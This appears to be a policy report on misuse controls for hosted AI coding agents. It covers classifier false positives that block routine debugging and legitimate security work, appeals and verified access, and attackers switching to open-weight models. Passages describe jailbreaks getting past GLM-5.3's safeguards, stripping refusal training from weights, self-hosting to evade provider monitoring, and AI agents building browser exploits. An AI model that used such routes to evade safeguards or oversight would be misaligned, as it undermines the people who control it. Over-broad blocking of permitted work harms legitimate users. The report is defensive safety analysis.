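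Students in hacking competitions do exercises designed to resemble attacks, and they have no client or employer to vouch for them. Some are also too young for OpenAI's verified access, which is open only to adults.

A maintainer of an open-source project may receive a report that a certain input crashes the program. To confirm it, the maintainer has an agent write code that triggers the crash and revise the code until it works. An attacker who wants to exploit the same bug starts the same way. The sessions differ only later, when the maintainer's session produces a fix and the attacker's produces an attack.

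People also get flagged for work that has little to do with security. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan (2026) counts at least ten substantial complaints that developers filed in the public Codex repository between April and July. They concern system administration, government software, internal documentation and routine maintenance of the user's own code. In one complaint, a defensive security team called the Codex app "operationally unusable". Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* reports that one developer was flagged while reorganising a program's interface and another while taking part in a machine-learning competition. OpenAI thanked one of the users and said the report would help it tune the classifier.

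These complaints show what kinds of work get flagged, but not how often. People with no problem have no reason to complain, many who are flagged don't bother, and nobody outside OpenAI can check what those who complained were really doing.

The error rate can also change suddenly. In July, OpenAI updated the instructions for Codex's automatic reviewer, which checks an agent's risky actions. According to Vaughan, the reviewer then began treating ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, and OpenAI restored the old version four days later. This reviewer mainly protects users from their own agents, but a misuse detector that follows written instructions could fail in the same way.

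### What the providers have published

Anthropic has been fairly open that it deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin. The margin catches more of the dangerous requests and limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks unblock only a narrow behaviour. If the margin is wide, a minor jailbreak unblocks something inside it, which is very unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic knew the wide margin on Fable 5 would frustrate people, but accepted this so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

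Anthropic acknowledged that the improved classifier it trained in June, after the Amazon researchers' bypass, flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Even before that change, the company had noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that many users found the safeguards too broad.

A "false positive" can mean either a block that departs from the provider's policy or any block that stops legitimate work. The two differ when the policy deliberately blocks some legitimate work. If Fable 5 blocks an honest penetration tester, for example, the classifier has followed Anthropic's policy correctly but has still stopped legitimate work. A provider that counts only departures from its policy will understate the burden on honest users.

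This difference affects how to interpret the best-known figure, that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions trigger a fallback. The Hacker News points out that this includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the false-positive rate. It also includes requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. But attackers presumably account for a tiny share of all sessions, so most users who trigger a fallback are probably honest, whether or not the flag was correct under the policy. In the invented example, a rate of 5% would affect 500,000 sessions a day. The figure also dates from the June launch, before the improved classifier made flags on routine coding more common.

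Later announcements give reductions instead of rates. Anthropic expected interventions to drop 85% between Fable 5 and Opus 5, but much of that drop probably comes from a looser policy, not a more accurate classifier. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, while penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs remain blocked. Anthropic could loosen the policy because Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at turning vulnerabilities into working exploits.

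In September, Anthropic updated Fable 5 to version 5.1. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* reports 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session, on average, than with the previous Fable 5 safeguards. If the comparison is with the stricter classifier from June, part of the reduction may only reverse the increase that classifier caused. However, Anthropic says Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyber work, so its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

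OpenAI has been vaguer: it expected GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", and its current API rules use similar words. Customers can't estimate their risk of being affected from either statement. Separate rates for security work, ordinary debugging and everything else would be more useful than even a precise share of all traffic.

### What outside tests add

The closest thing to an independent measurement is Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Mercor, a company that runs its own benchmarks, tested Fable 5 at its launch and again after Anthropic re-released it with the improved classifier. On APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks, the share of tasks that the model solved at the first attempt fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from debugging tasks, in which the model has to diagnose faults from the kind of records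 a live system produces:

| Type of task | At launch | After the re-release |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from system records | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Integrating software | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Professional services (a separate benchmark) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, which hands blocked requests to Opus 4.8. This is plausible, since the drop was in the kind of work Anthropic had warned about, but its size is surprising. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, about 20 points below Fable 5's original score. If it had taken over tasks at random, it would have had to take over about half of them to lower the score by 10 points. Perhaps the classifier triggers far more often on this sort of debugging than in the average session, or mostly interrupts tasks on which Opus 4.8 is especially weak. Something else about the model may also have changed. Mercor doesn't report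 how many tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, and that number would help separate these explanations.

Anthropic's own results suggest that safeguards reduce performance less in the newer model. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, with its normal safeguards on. Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scores 60.9%. Some of the five-point gap may come from security tasks that Anthropic means to block, rather than from mistaken blocks, but intended blocks also affect developers who need to do such tasks.

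The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that evaluators should report the performance developers can count on in practice as well as a model's peak score. It also notes that any score measured with the classifiers on can become outdated, because Anthropic can retune them at any time. Evaluators therefore need to record the test date and the number of interventions, and repeat the tests after each major change.

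### Remedies and what each gives up

The most direct remedy is to define the forbidden work more narrowly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an example from another field. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology queries because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

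Cyber safeguards may be harder to improve this way. The first biology rules were so broad that Anthropic could exempt questions about lab results and symptoms without allowing anything close to dangerous work, and the company still blocks professional research in fields such as virology. The cyber rules already allow ordinary debugging, so most of the remaining mistakes probably come from failing to distinguish it from the forbidden kind. Narrower rules also reduce the safety margin, which makes a minor jailbreak more likely to unblock something harmful. Each exemption also gives attackers a harmless kind of work to imitate.

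Second-stage review keeps the broad rules but checks the flags before anyone acts on them. In the invented example, it misses seven or eight malicious sessions a day that the first stage had found. It also takes time, so a fast attacker can finish before the review ends. At ten minutes per review, the provider would need about 210 full-time reviewers if people checked all 10,075 flags, or three or four if a model did the second stage and people read only the 168 sessions that remained. Either way, customers have to accept closer reading of their code.

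Acting on single requests instead of whole accounts reduces the harm from each mistake. When OpenAI still checked whole accounts, one user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's developer forum, complained that false triggers were locking people out of the model. With request-level action, a false trigger might block only one answer, but an attacker who is caught also loses only one.

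The benefit to honest users is smaller if the classifier reads the whole conversation. Vaughan infers from the complaints that once a Codex session includes enough talk of security, the classifier becomes more likely to flag later harmless commands. But without that history, the classifier can't recognise small corrections to a malicious program.

Visible notices spare users from having to work out what happened, though they don't reduce the number of mistakes. In February 2026, a Codex subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, that the service had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs, which few people would do, and found that GPT-5.2 was answering.

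Notifying users when a safeguard triggers also helps attackers, so a provider that adds these notices may make the safeguard broader. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had hidden one of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered requests about developing advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic apologised, made the safeguard visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It didn't attribute those false positives to the visibility, but a safeguard that attackers can easily test does need a wider margin for error.

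Appeals can correct mistakes that the other remedies miss if users know what they are appealing against. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes using Codex to build a tool that exports account records from the developer's own platform. Codex completed the task without refusing, but about a day later OpenAI sent an automated warning for cyber abuse. The developer appealed and explained the project, but OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the request or the rule involved. Other support channels only referred the developer back to the first decision. In a closing reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, the company called the criticism useful and said it had no timeline to share.

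This is only the developer's account, and OpenAI may have had evidence that the developer left out. Even so, an innocent person can't learn anything from such a process. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a second Codex customer asked for much the same information, including which request had led to the warning.

Explanations can also help attackers, but naming the session and the general rule would reveal fairly little if the warning arrives a day after the work, since an attacker could learn only one result a day from each account. A provider that explains more also has to pay people to read the replies, and some attackers will persuade reviewers to restore their access. If 100 innocent users and 68 attackers all appealed, and reviewers judged 90% of each group correctly, 90 innocent users and about seven attackers would regain access.

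Appeals also need to be decided quickly. During one of OpenAI's seven-day API suspensions, a developer with a deadline may not be able to wait even two days for a decision. Successful appeals also give the provider confirmed examples of the detector's mistakes, which it can use for retraining. But the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many mistakes the detector makes, because many people will switch to another product instead of appealing.

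Verified access comes last because it burdens users the most, requiring them to give up time and privacy to avoid the provider's mistakes. It suits people who do security work every day. But the developer who built the export tool had no reason to consider the tool security work, and probably wouldn't have applied for access beforehand. OpenAI wanted very few users to need its verified-access programme.

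Joining doesn't always solve the problem either. The subscriber on *Ask HN* was switched to GPT-5.2 again after verifying their identity. Vaughan reports that some users waited weeks for approval, and cites a complaint that false flags had also blocked verification. Exempting users also makes the provider less likely to stop any misuse by them.

### Whether blocking defenders costs more security than it buys

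The argument against broad blocks starts from the value of finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic notes that security professionals have long considered it a net benefit to find flaws and disclose them responsibly, because reports help the people who can fix the flaws more than they help attackers. The US government broadly agrees. The gains from strong models can be large. The Hacker News reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had caught with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

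Blocks are hardest to justify when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In its dispute with the US government in June, Anthropic argued that other models, including GPT-5.5, offered the ability in question and that defenders used it every day. Anthropic later blocked that ability itself, and the same argument counts against that decision. Blocks can also drive away honest customers. Joseph Perla, whose company directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

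Finding a flaw, however, protects nobody until someone fixes it. According to The Hacker News, open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they can't write patches fast enough, and a serious flaw found through Glasswing takes about two weeks to patch on average. Attackers can move faster, since Mythos Preview built working Linux exploits in under a day each, for a few thousand dollars or less, given only a published flaw and its patch. Many organisations take longer than that to install a patch. With unrestricted access for everyone, defenders would find more flaws but might not fix them sooner, while attackers would get working exploits sooner.

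Suppose each false flag in the invented example takes 15 minutes of a developer's time, worth $25. With the first stage alone, 10,000 false flags cost $250,000 a day, or about $3,300 for each malicious session flagged. Adding an independent second stage reduces the cost per malicious session to about $37, while adding one that performs poorly on the hard cases reduces it to about $740. A successful intrusion can easily cost its victim more than $3,300, so even the first stage alone might be worth having.

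Two effects could reverse that result. If nine out of ten flagged attackers finish the job with another model, the first stage costs $33,000 for each attack it prevents. A lost quarter of an hour can also cost far more than $25 if a maintainer would have spent it fixing a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use. Neither side has reliable figures for these effects.

Whether blocking is justified probably depends on the task. There is a good case for blocking exploit development by default and exempting verified testers, because it gives attackers what they most lack and defenders can often repair a flaw without a finished exploit. The case is much weaker for blocking incident response, ordinary debugging or the search for flaws that other models can already find. Those blocks do little to stop an attacker who can switch models, and they slow down the people who have to make the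 repairs.

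## When attackers run open-weight models themselves

An attacker who runs an open-weight model with their own scaffold on their own machine avoids every control that depends on a provider. Nobody restricts the sandbox's network, withholds tools, checks identities, reads the session for signs of malware or suspends the account. No fallback model takes over, and investigators have no provider records of the case to search later. The refusals that the developer trained into the model remain at first, but the attacker can weaken them by altering its parameters.

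The loss is also permanent. A provider that finds a gap in its safeguards can fix it or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Many people who use open-weight models don't run them on their own machines, though, and some arrangements leave another company in a position to interfere:

| How the attacker uses the model | Who else can read the requests | Who can cut the attacker off |
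|---|---|---|
| Buys access from a company that hosts it | The hosting company | The hosting company |
| Runs it on rented machines | Normally nobody | The cloud company, which sees an account and how much computing it uses |
| Runs it on their own machines | Nobody | Nobody |

A company that hosts an open-weight model could apply most of the controls that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but its customers can run the same model elsewhere.

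### How far open-weight models lag

The value of controls on hosted models depends partly on how much worse the open-weight alternatives are. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases.

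The first test used 70 narrow tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded beginner could solve to eight that require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The same closed models remained the closest matches when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

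The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a practice network, with ten runs per model and up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models for cyber work. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

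AISI treats the practice-network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The result also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

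Several other groups have estimated the gap. In May, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's separate cyber index to place GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had launched in August. Lyptus Research measured how long the 291 tasks in its study would take human experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also estimated the gap for GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

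| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for V4-Pro |
| AISI | Long attack on a practice network | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

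These estimates agree fairly well, considering how differently the groups made them, but they don't establish that the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed for cyber work, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate for general ability of around three months in October 2025 and found a slightly larger gap of four months the following May.

The choice of tests also affects how far behind open models appear. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It adds that some of the extra gap may come from faults at the companies that host open models for private tests.

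Press coverage can make the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than specialised tests do. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivalling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agent work for about half the cost. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities below those of Opus 4.8 and well below those of the strongest closed US models.

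AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 did so on one kind of work, building browser exploits. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

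GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks. The Straits Times reports that it completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. The Decoder reports that another open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and CAISI but was far behind the leading US models.

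These comparisons measure ability, but an attacker also needs a model that complies. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular also reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks. A model six months behind the frontier may therefore help an attacker more than a more capable one that refuses.

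For some tasks, it makes no difference that open-weight models lag behind the strongest models. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, reproduced the output that led to Fable 5's suspension in June.

### Which models attackers use

Most of the evidence shows attackers using hosted models. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier research on criminal use and found that it mainly involved models in the cloud. Criminals either got around the models' safeguards or used versions without any. One study in the review found that they targeted OpenAI more often than any other vendor. The ScopeCreep developer, the hackers whose exposed records Talos studied and the criminals linked to ShinyHunters all used hosted models.

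This evidence is heavily biased towards hosted models, however, because OpenAI and Anthropic can report only what happens on their own services. An attacker who runs everything on their own hardware appears in none of their reports, and a victim usually can't tell which model wrote the program. Much of the evidence also predates GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The evidence shows that many attackers still used hosted models when they could have used open ones, but it can't show what share of all attackers they were.

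Price doesn't explain why they stay. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

Hardware is a better explanation for those who would want to run the model themselves. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 GB, the entire memory of four standard H100 processors, which leaves no memory for the computation itself. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would halve that, but might reduce quality. An attacker can rent the hardware or pay a hosting company instead of buying it, but then another company has an account for the attacker under some name.

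The strongest hosted models are better than open-weight models at long tasks, and they come with coding agents that many attackers already know how to use. Attackers with a stolen API key can use the service for free, and many of their requests get through because they look like ordinary programming. Attackers therefore have little reason to switch to open-weight models until the controls on hosted models become more trouble than switching.

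An October experiment shows how far attackers could get by running an open-weight model themselves. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 access to security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model had 48 hours to work out what each fix repaired and build a web page that exploited the flaw. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The result depended on the execution loop, in which the agent diagnosed crashes, dropped failing approaches and tried again.

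The $1,000 excludes much of the effort. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. But a group that wanted to attack many people could spread the initial cost over every exploit it built and sell the results.

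Attackers can do simple jobs with models small enough to run on a laptop. Hortea and colleagues tested seven such models, each with at most 1.5 billion parameters, on two narrow malicious programming tasks. The largest model, in its best configuration, almost always produced working code within five attempts, and feedback from running the code improved results. Controls on hosted models offer almost no protection against work that a model of this size can do.

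### What switching does to the benefit

In an invented example, attackers succeed 88% of the time with an uncontrolled hosted model, 42% with a controlled one, and 70% with an open-weight substitute. If a share s of attackers switch to the open-weight model when controls are introduced, overall success is (1 − s) × 42% + s × 70%. The controls therefore cut success from 88% to 42% if nobody switches, 56% if half switch, and 70% if everyone does, which are reductions of 46, 32 and 18 percentage points.

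The benefit shrinks as the substitute improves:

| Success with the substitute | Overall success if half switch | Points removed | Overall success if all switch | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 42 | 50% | 38 |
| 70% | 56% | 32 | 70% | 18 |
| 80% | 61% | 27 | 80% | 8 |
| 88% | 65% | 23 | 88% | 0 |

Once every attacker has switched to an open-weight model, their success depends only on the quality of that model. If a provider then tightened its controls until success on its hosted model fell from 42% to 20%, overall success would not change, because no attackers would still be using the hosted model. Tighter controls can even increase overall success. If hosted success falls to 20% but the added difficulty raises the share of attackers who switch from half to four-fifths, overall success rises from 56% to 60%.

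If the open-weight substitute works less than 42% of the time, a well-informed attacker has no reason to switch to it, and the controls keep their full effect. This is most likely on long intrusions, where open-weight models do worst compared with the best hosted ones. For writing a short malicious script, the two may be equally good. If so, the controls only affect attackers who don't know this or don't bother to switch.

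The benefit also changes over time. Suppose the substitute improves by three points a month on a given task, from 70% to 88% in six months. If every attacker switches to it, the controls remove nine points on average over that period and nothing afterwards. By then, newer hosted models can probably do harder tasks that the substitute can't, so controls on those tasks are useful again. A provider that keeps the same controls for years therefore limits attackers' access to a changing set of abilities, each for a few months.

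The example leaves out attackers who give up. If one in ten gives up when blocked and the other nine switch, the original group's success rate falls to 63%. Beginners are probably the most likely to give up, since someone who can't debug a program may also struggle to set up a model and a scaffold. However, hosting companies remove most of that difficulty.

### Whether hosted controls are still worth having

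The argument that hosted controls are futile is strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have. On one benchmark, GLM-5.3 builds exploits about as often as Mythos Preview. It is also cheap to use and rarely refuses requests. An attacker has to switch to an open-weight model only once, while legitimate customers of hosted models repeatedly face false alarms and identity checks.

Some defenders are also looking for alternatives to hosted models. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini say their security company, Hacktron, began testing open-weight models partly because hosted ones were blocking defensive work, sometimes without notice. They ran eight models in the same scaffold and counted how many of 15 recently fixed flaws in a web application each one found. They concluded that open-weight models narrowly trailed the best closed ones. The test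 came from a vendor and used one small application.

This argument is a better reason to drop particular blocks than to drop controls altogether. It would be decisive for many tasks if attackers always used the best model available to them, but many haven't switched to open-weight models, and hosted models still have an advantage in the hardest intrusions.

Others defend the controls because they give defenders time. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could look for flaws before attackers had a similar model. AISI calls the lag a short window for defenders to prepare. A delay of four to seven months is valuable if defenders use it to repair software that would otherwise stay vulnerable for years. It is much less useful to an organisation that had no access to the restricted model and doesn't install patches promptly.

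Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the stakes were as high as this defence implies. He had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, and some people called it Black October. At the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He also pointed out that an exploit like the one for Firefox is only one step in an attack, since somebody still has to get victims to the page.

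A quiet month after GLM-5.3's release doesn't show whether the delay helped. The model may be less dangerous than people feared, in which case the delay achieved little, or defenders may have used the preceding months to fix the flaws it would have found, as Anthropic intended. The October disclosures don't settle the question either, because defenders also use AI models to find flaws and then publish them.

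A more troubling objection is that controls push serious attackers to run models themselves, where providers can't observe them. Investigators can get prompts, files, payment details and network addresses from hosted services, and the companies have used these to ban groups and warn others. Suppose a service has 100 attackers, 20 of them highly skilled, and detects 30% of both the skilled and the less skilled. It finds 30 people, including six of the skilled ones. If all 20 skilled attackers leave because of stricter blocks, the service still finds 24 people, but none of those who could do the most damage.

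That loss is real, but letting attackers stay in order to watch them also helps them. The 20 skilled attackers get the best help available until the provider detects them, and in this example it never detects 14 of them. Attackers who leave have to use a weaker model, at least on long intrusions.

A provider can reconcile these arguments by deciding task by task whether to block. Blocking makes sense when the hosted model is far better at the task than any open-weight model, because an attacker who switches loses a lot of capability. When an open-weight model does the task just as well, blocking achieves little and the provider can no longer observe the attacker. In that case, it is probably better to monitor the attacker quietly and then act against the account. The provider would have to revise which tasks it blocks every few months as open-weight models improve.

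### Companies that host open models

Hosting companies are the most promising place to restore some control because they receive the requests, but so far they seem to do little with them. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through commercial services and triggered no safeguard or refusal from any provider, including Z.ai. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but they say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's.

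The methods for detecting repeated debugging would work at these companies too. A classifier that reads text can check any model's conversations, but a probe works on only one model, so a company that hosts 50 models would have to train 50 probes. Some hosting companies promise not to keep customers' data, which protects privacy but leaves little material for detecting a project that stretches over days.

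Competition among hosting companies is the larger difficulty, because an attacker needs to find only one that doesn't screen for malware. KrASIA reported that Z.ai first planned to limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. Z.ai delayed the release of the weights for two weeks of safety checks with vetted security partners, then released them under a licence that lets others use and modify the model freely. After that, any company with enough hardware could offer the model without Z.ai's restrictions.

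Common rules would help, but governments haven't required them. The White House's new voluntary framework includes cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Checks on cloud customers

A company that rents out machines knows much less about what its customers are doing than one that hosts a model. It can see who pays, how much computing they use and where their traffic goes, but it doesn't normally read what runs on the machine, and customers would object if it did. It can ask customers for identification and act on complaints that a rented machine is attacking other systems.

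A company that rents out computing power can't easily identify an attacker by the size of the bill. A long attack run with GLM-5.2 costs an estimated $46, and each Firefox exploit took about $1,000 of computing, amounts that ordinary businesses spend without attracting notice. Checking only very large customers would miss this work. Checking everyone who rents a few powerful processors would catch more, but it would burden students, researchers and small firms. Attackers could still use stolen accounts or providers in countries that don't require such checks.

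### Safeguards trained into the weights

Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so unlike a classifier on a server, it is still present when attackers run the model themselves. But anyone who has the weights can change them. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less and still performed most of its normal tasks. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse. In its tests, V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but this barely slowed the work.

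Such training is particularly weak against misuse that develops over many rounds. A model might learn to stop when a conversation as a whole shows somebody debugging malware, but whoever controls the scaffold decides how much of the conversation the model receives. The provider of a hosted model can compare the request with its own records, whereas a downloaded model has only the text that the scaffold sends it.

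A model that never learned the dangerous skill would be a more durable safeguard, since attackers would have no refusals to remove. This is hard to achieve for cyber work because debugging an exploit draws on the same knowledge of memory, networks and error messages as debugging anything else. Removing that knowledge would probably leave a model that programs poorly. Developers can still test a model before release and give software makers time to prepare. The two weeks Z.ai allowed added about an eighth to a four-month lag, and the extra time helps defenders only if they know what to look for.

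### Defences at the target

Defences at the target work no matter which model the attacker uses or where it runs. Lock-outs after repeated failures are among the most useful of these defences. They prevent the attacker from resetting the target and trying again.

Suppose each live attempt on a company's login system has an independent 10% chance of success. With 50 attempts, an attacker gets in 99.5% of the time. If the system locks the attacker out after three failures, that falls to 27%. The protection is weaker for companies as a group, because an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can make three attempts at each of 100 companies and expect to get into 27. Companies can reduce that number by sharing alerts, so that an attacker caught by one company gets fewer attempts at the others.

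Lock-outs give little protection if the defender's systems miss the failed attempts or the attacker has practised on a copy of the target. In the Firefox experiment, all the failed attempts took place offline, so a victim would have encountered only the finished exploit.

Developers can counter that kind of attack by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Ament and colleagues advise them to keep security fixes private until they can ship them, and to move fixes from test versions to the main release faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but the exploits took less than two days to build, so attackers still have enough time if a fix is public for most of a week before it ships.

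Defenders can also run open-weight models without waiting for a provider's approval. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Automatic updates and lock-outs that suppliers switch on by default would protect hospitals without requiring their staff to keep pace.

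## Testing whether the controls work

A provider can estimate by calculation how much loop-level controls reduce misuse, but to measure the effect, it has to let agents attempt complete attacks with the controls on and off. An outside evaluator could run the same test if the provider agreed to switch the controls off.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. For instance, a provider might require that an unverified customer with $1,000, one week and no expert help can complete no more harmful tasks with its hosted model than with the best open-weight model. If the provider sets no requirement in advance, it can present almost any result as a success.

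### Tasks and conditions

Each task should be a whole job, such as turning a known flaw into a working exploit, getting malware to run on an unfamiliar machine, or crossing a practice network. It needs an automatic check of whether the agent succeeded. It also needs a closed environment, which OpenAI found hard to build in 2026.

To show that controls lower the completion rate, a test needs tasks that the agent can complete without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes results from Doing Life, an AISI practice network with antivirus software on every machine. No model that AISI tested completed it, so controls couldn't have lowered the completion rate. The best runs reached step 21 of 23, however, so an evaluator could still measure whether controls reduce the number of steps completed. ExploitBench allows similar partial credit by dividing an exploit into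 16 measurable stages.

The evaluator then runs the same tasks with no controls, with each control alone, and with all of them together. The combined run is necessary because controls can interact. In the program with five faults, a retry cap and hidden error messages each stop few attempts alone, but together they stop most. Controls can also overlap. If two classifiers catch the same attacks, using both adds little protection over using one.

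Testing all the components at once is often impractical. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, by AISI and its collaborators, proposes testing them separately and combining the results into one estimate of how much the safeguards slow attackers down. That saves work, but the estimate will be wrong if it ignores interactions between components.

Three further runs help to interpret the results. In the first, the model gives a single answer and can't run anything, which provides a baseline without the loop. In the second, the attackers know what the controls are and try to get around them. The third uses the best open-weight model in a scaffold tuned for it, because a poor scaffold would make that model look weaker than it is and the hosted controls look more useful than they are.

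The evaluator also needs many runs. If all 50 runs of a test fail, the true success rate could still be about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures. Repeating the same few tasks provides less evidence, because a control that stops one run of a task will probably stop the others.

### What to measure

The main measure is the share of harmful tasks that the agent completes. The evaluator should also record separately how many human hours and how much computing the attacker uses, since an attacker can buy extra computing more easily than hire extra skilled people.

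What the agent has achieved before it is detected matters more than how much time or how many rounds detection took. A flag in round 20 is early if the agent has only explored the target, but too late if the exploit worked in round 15.

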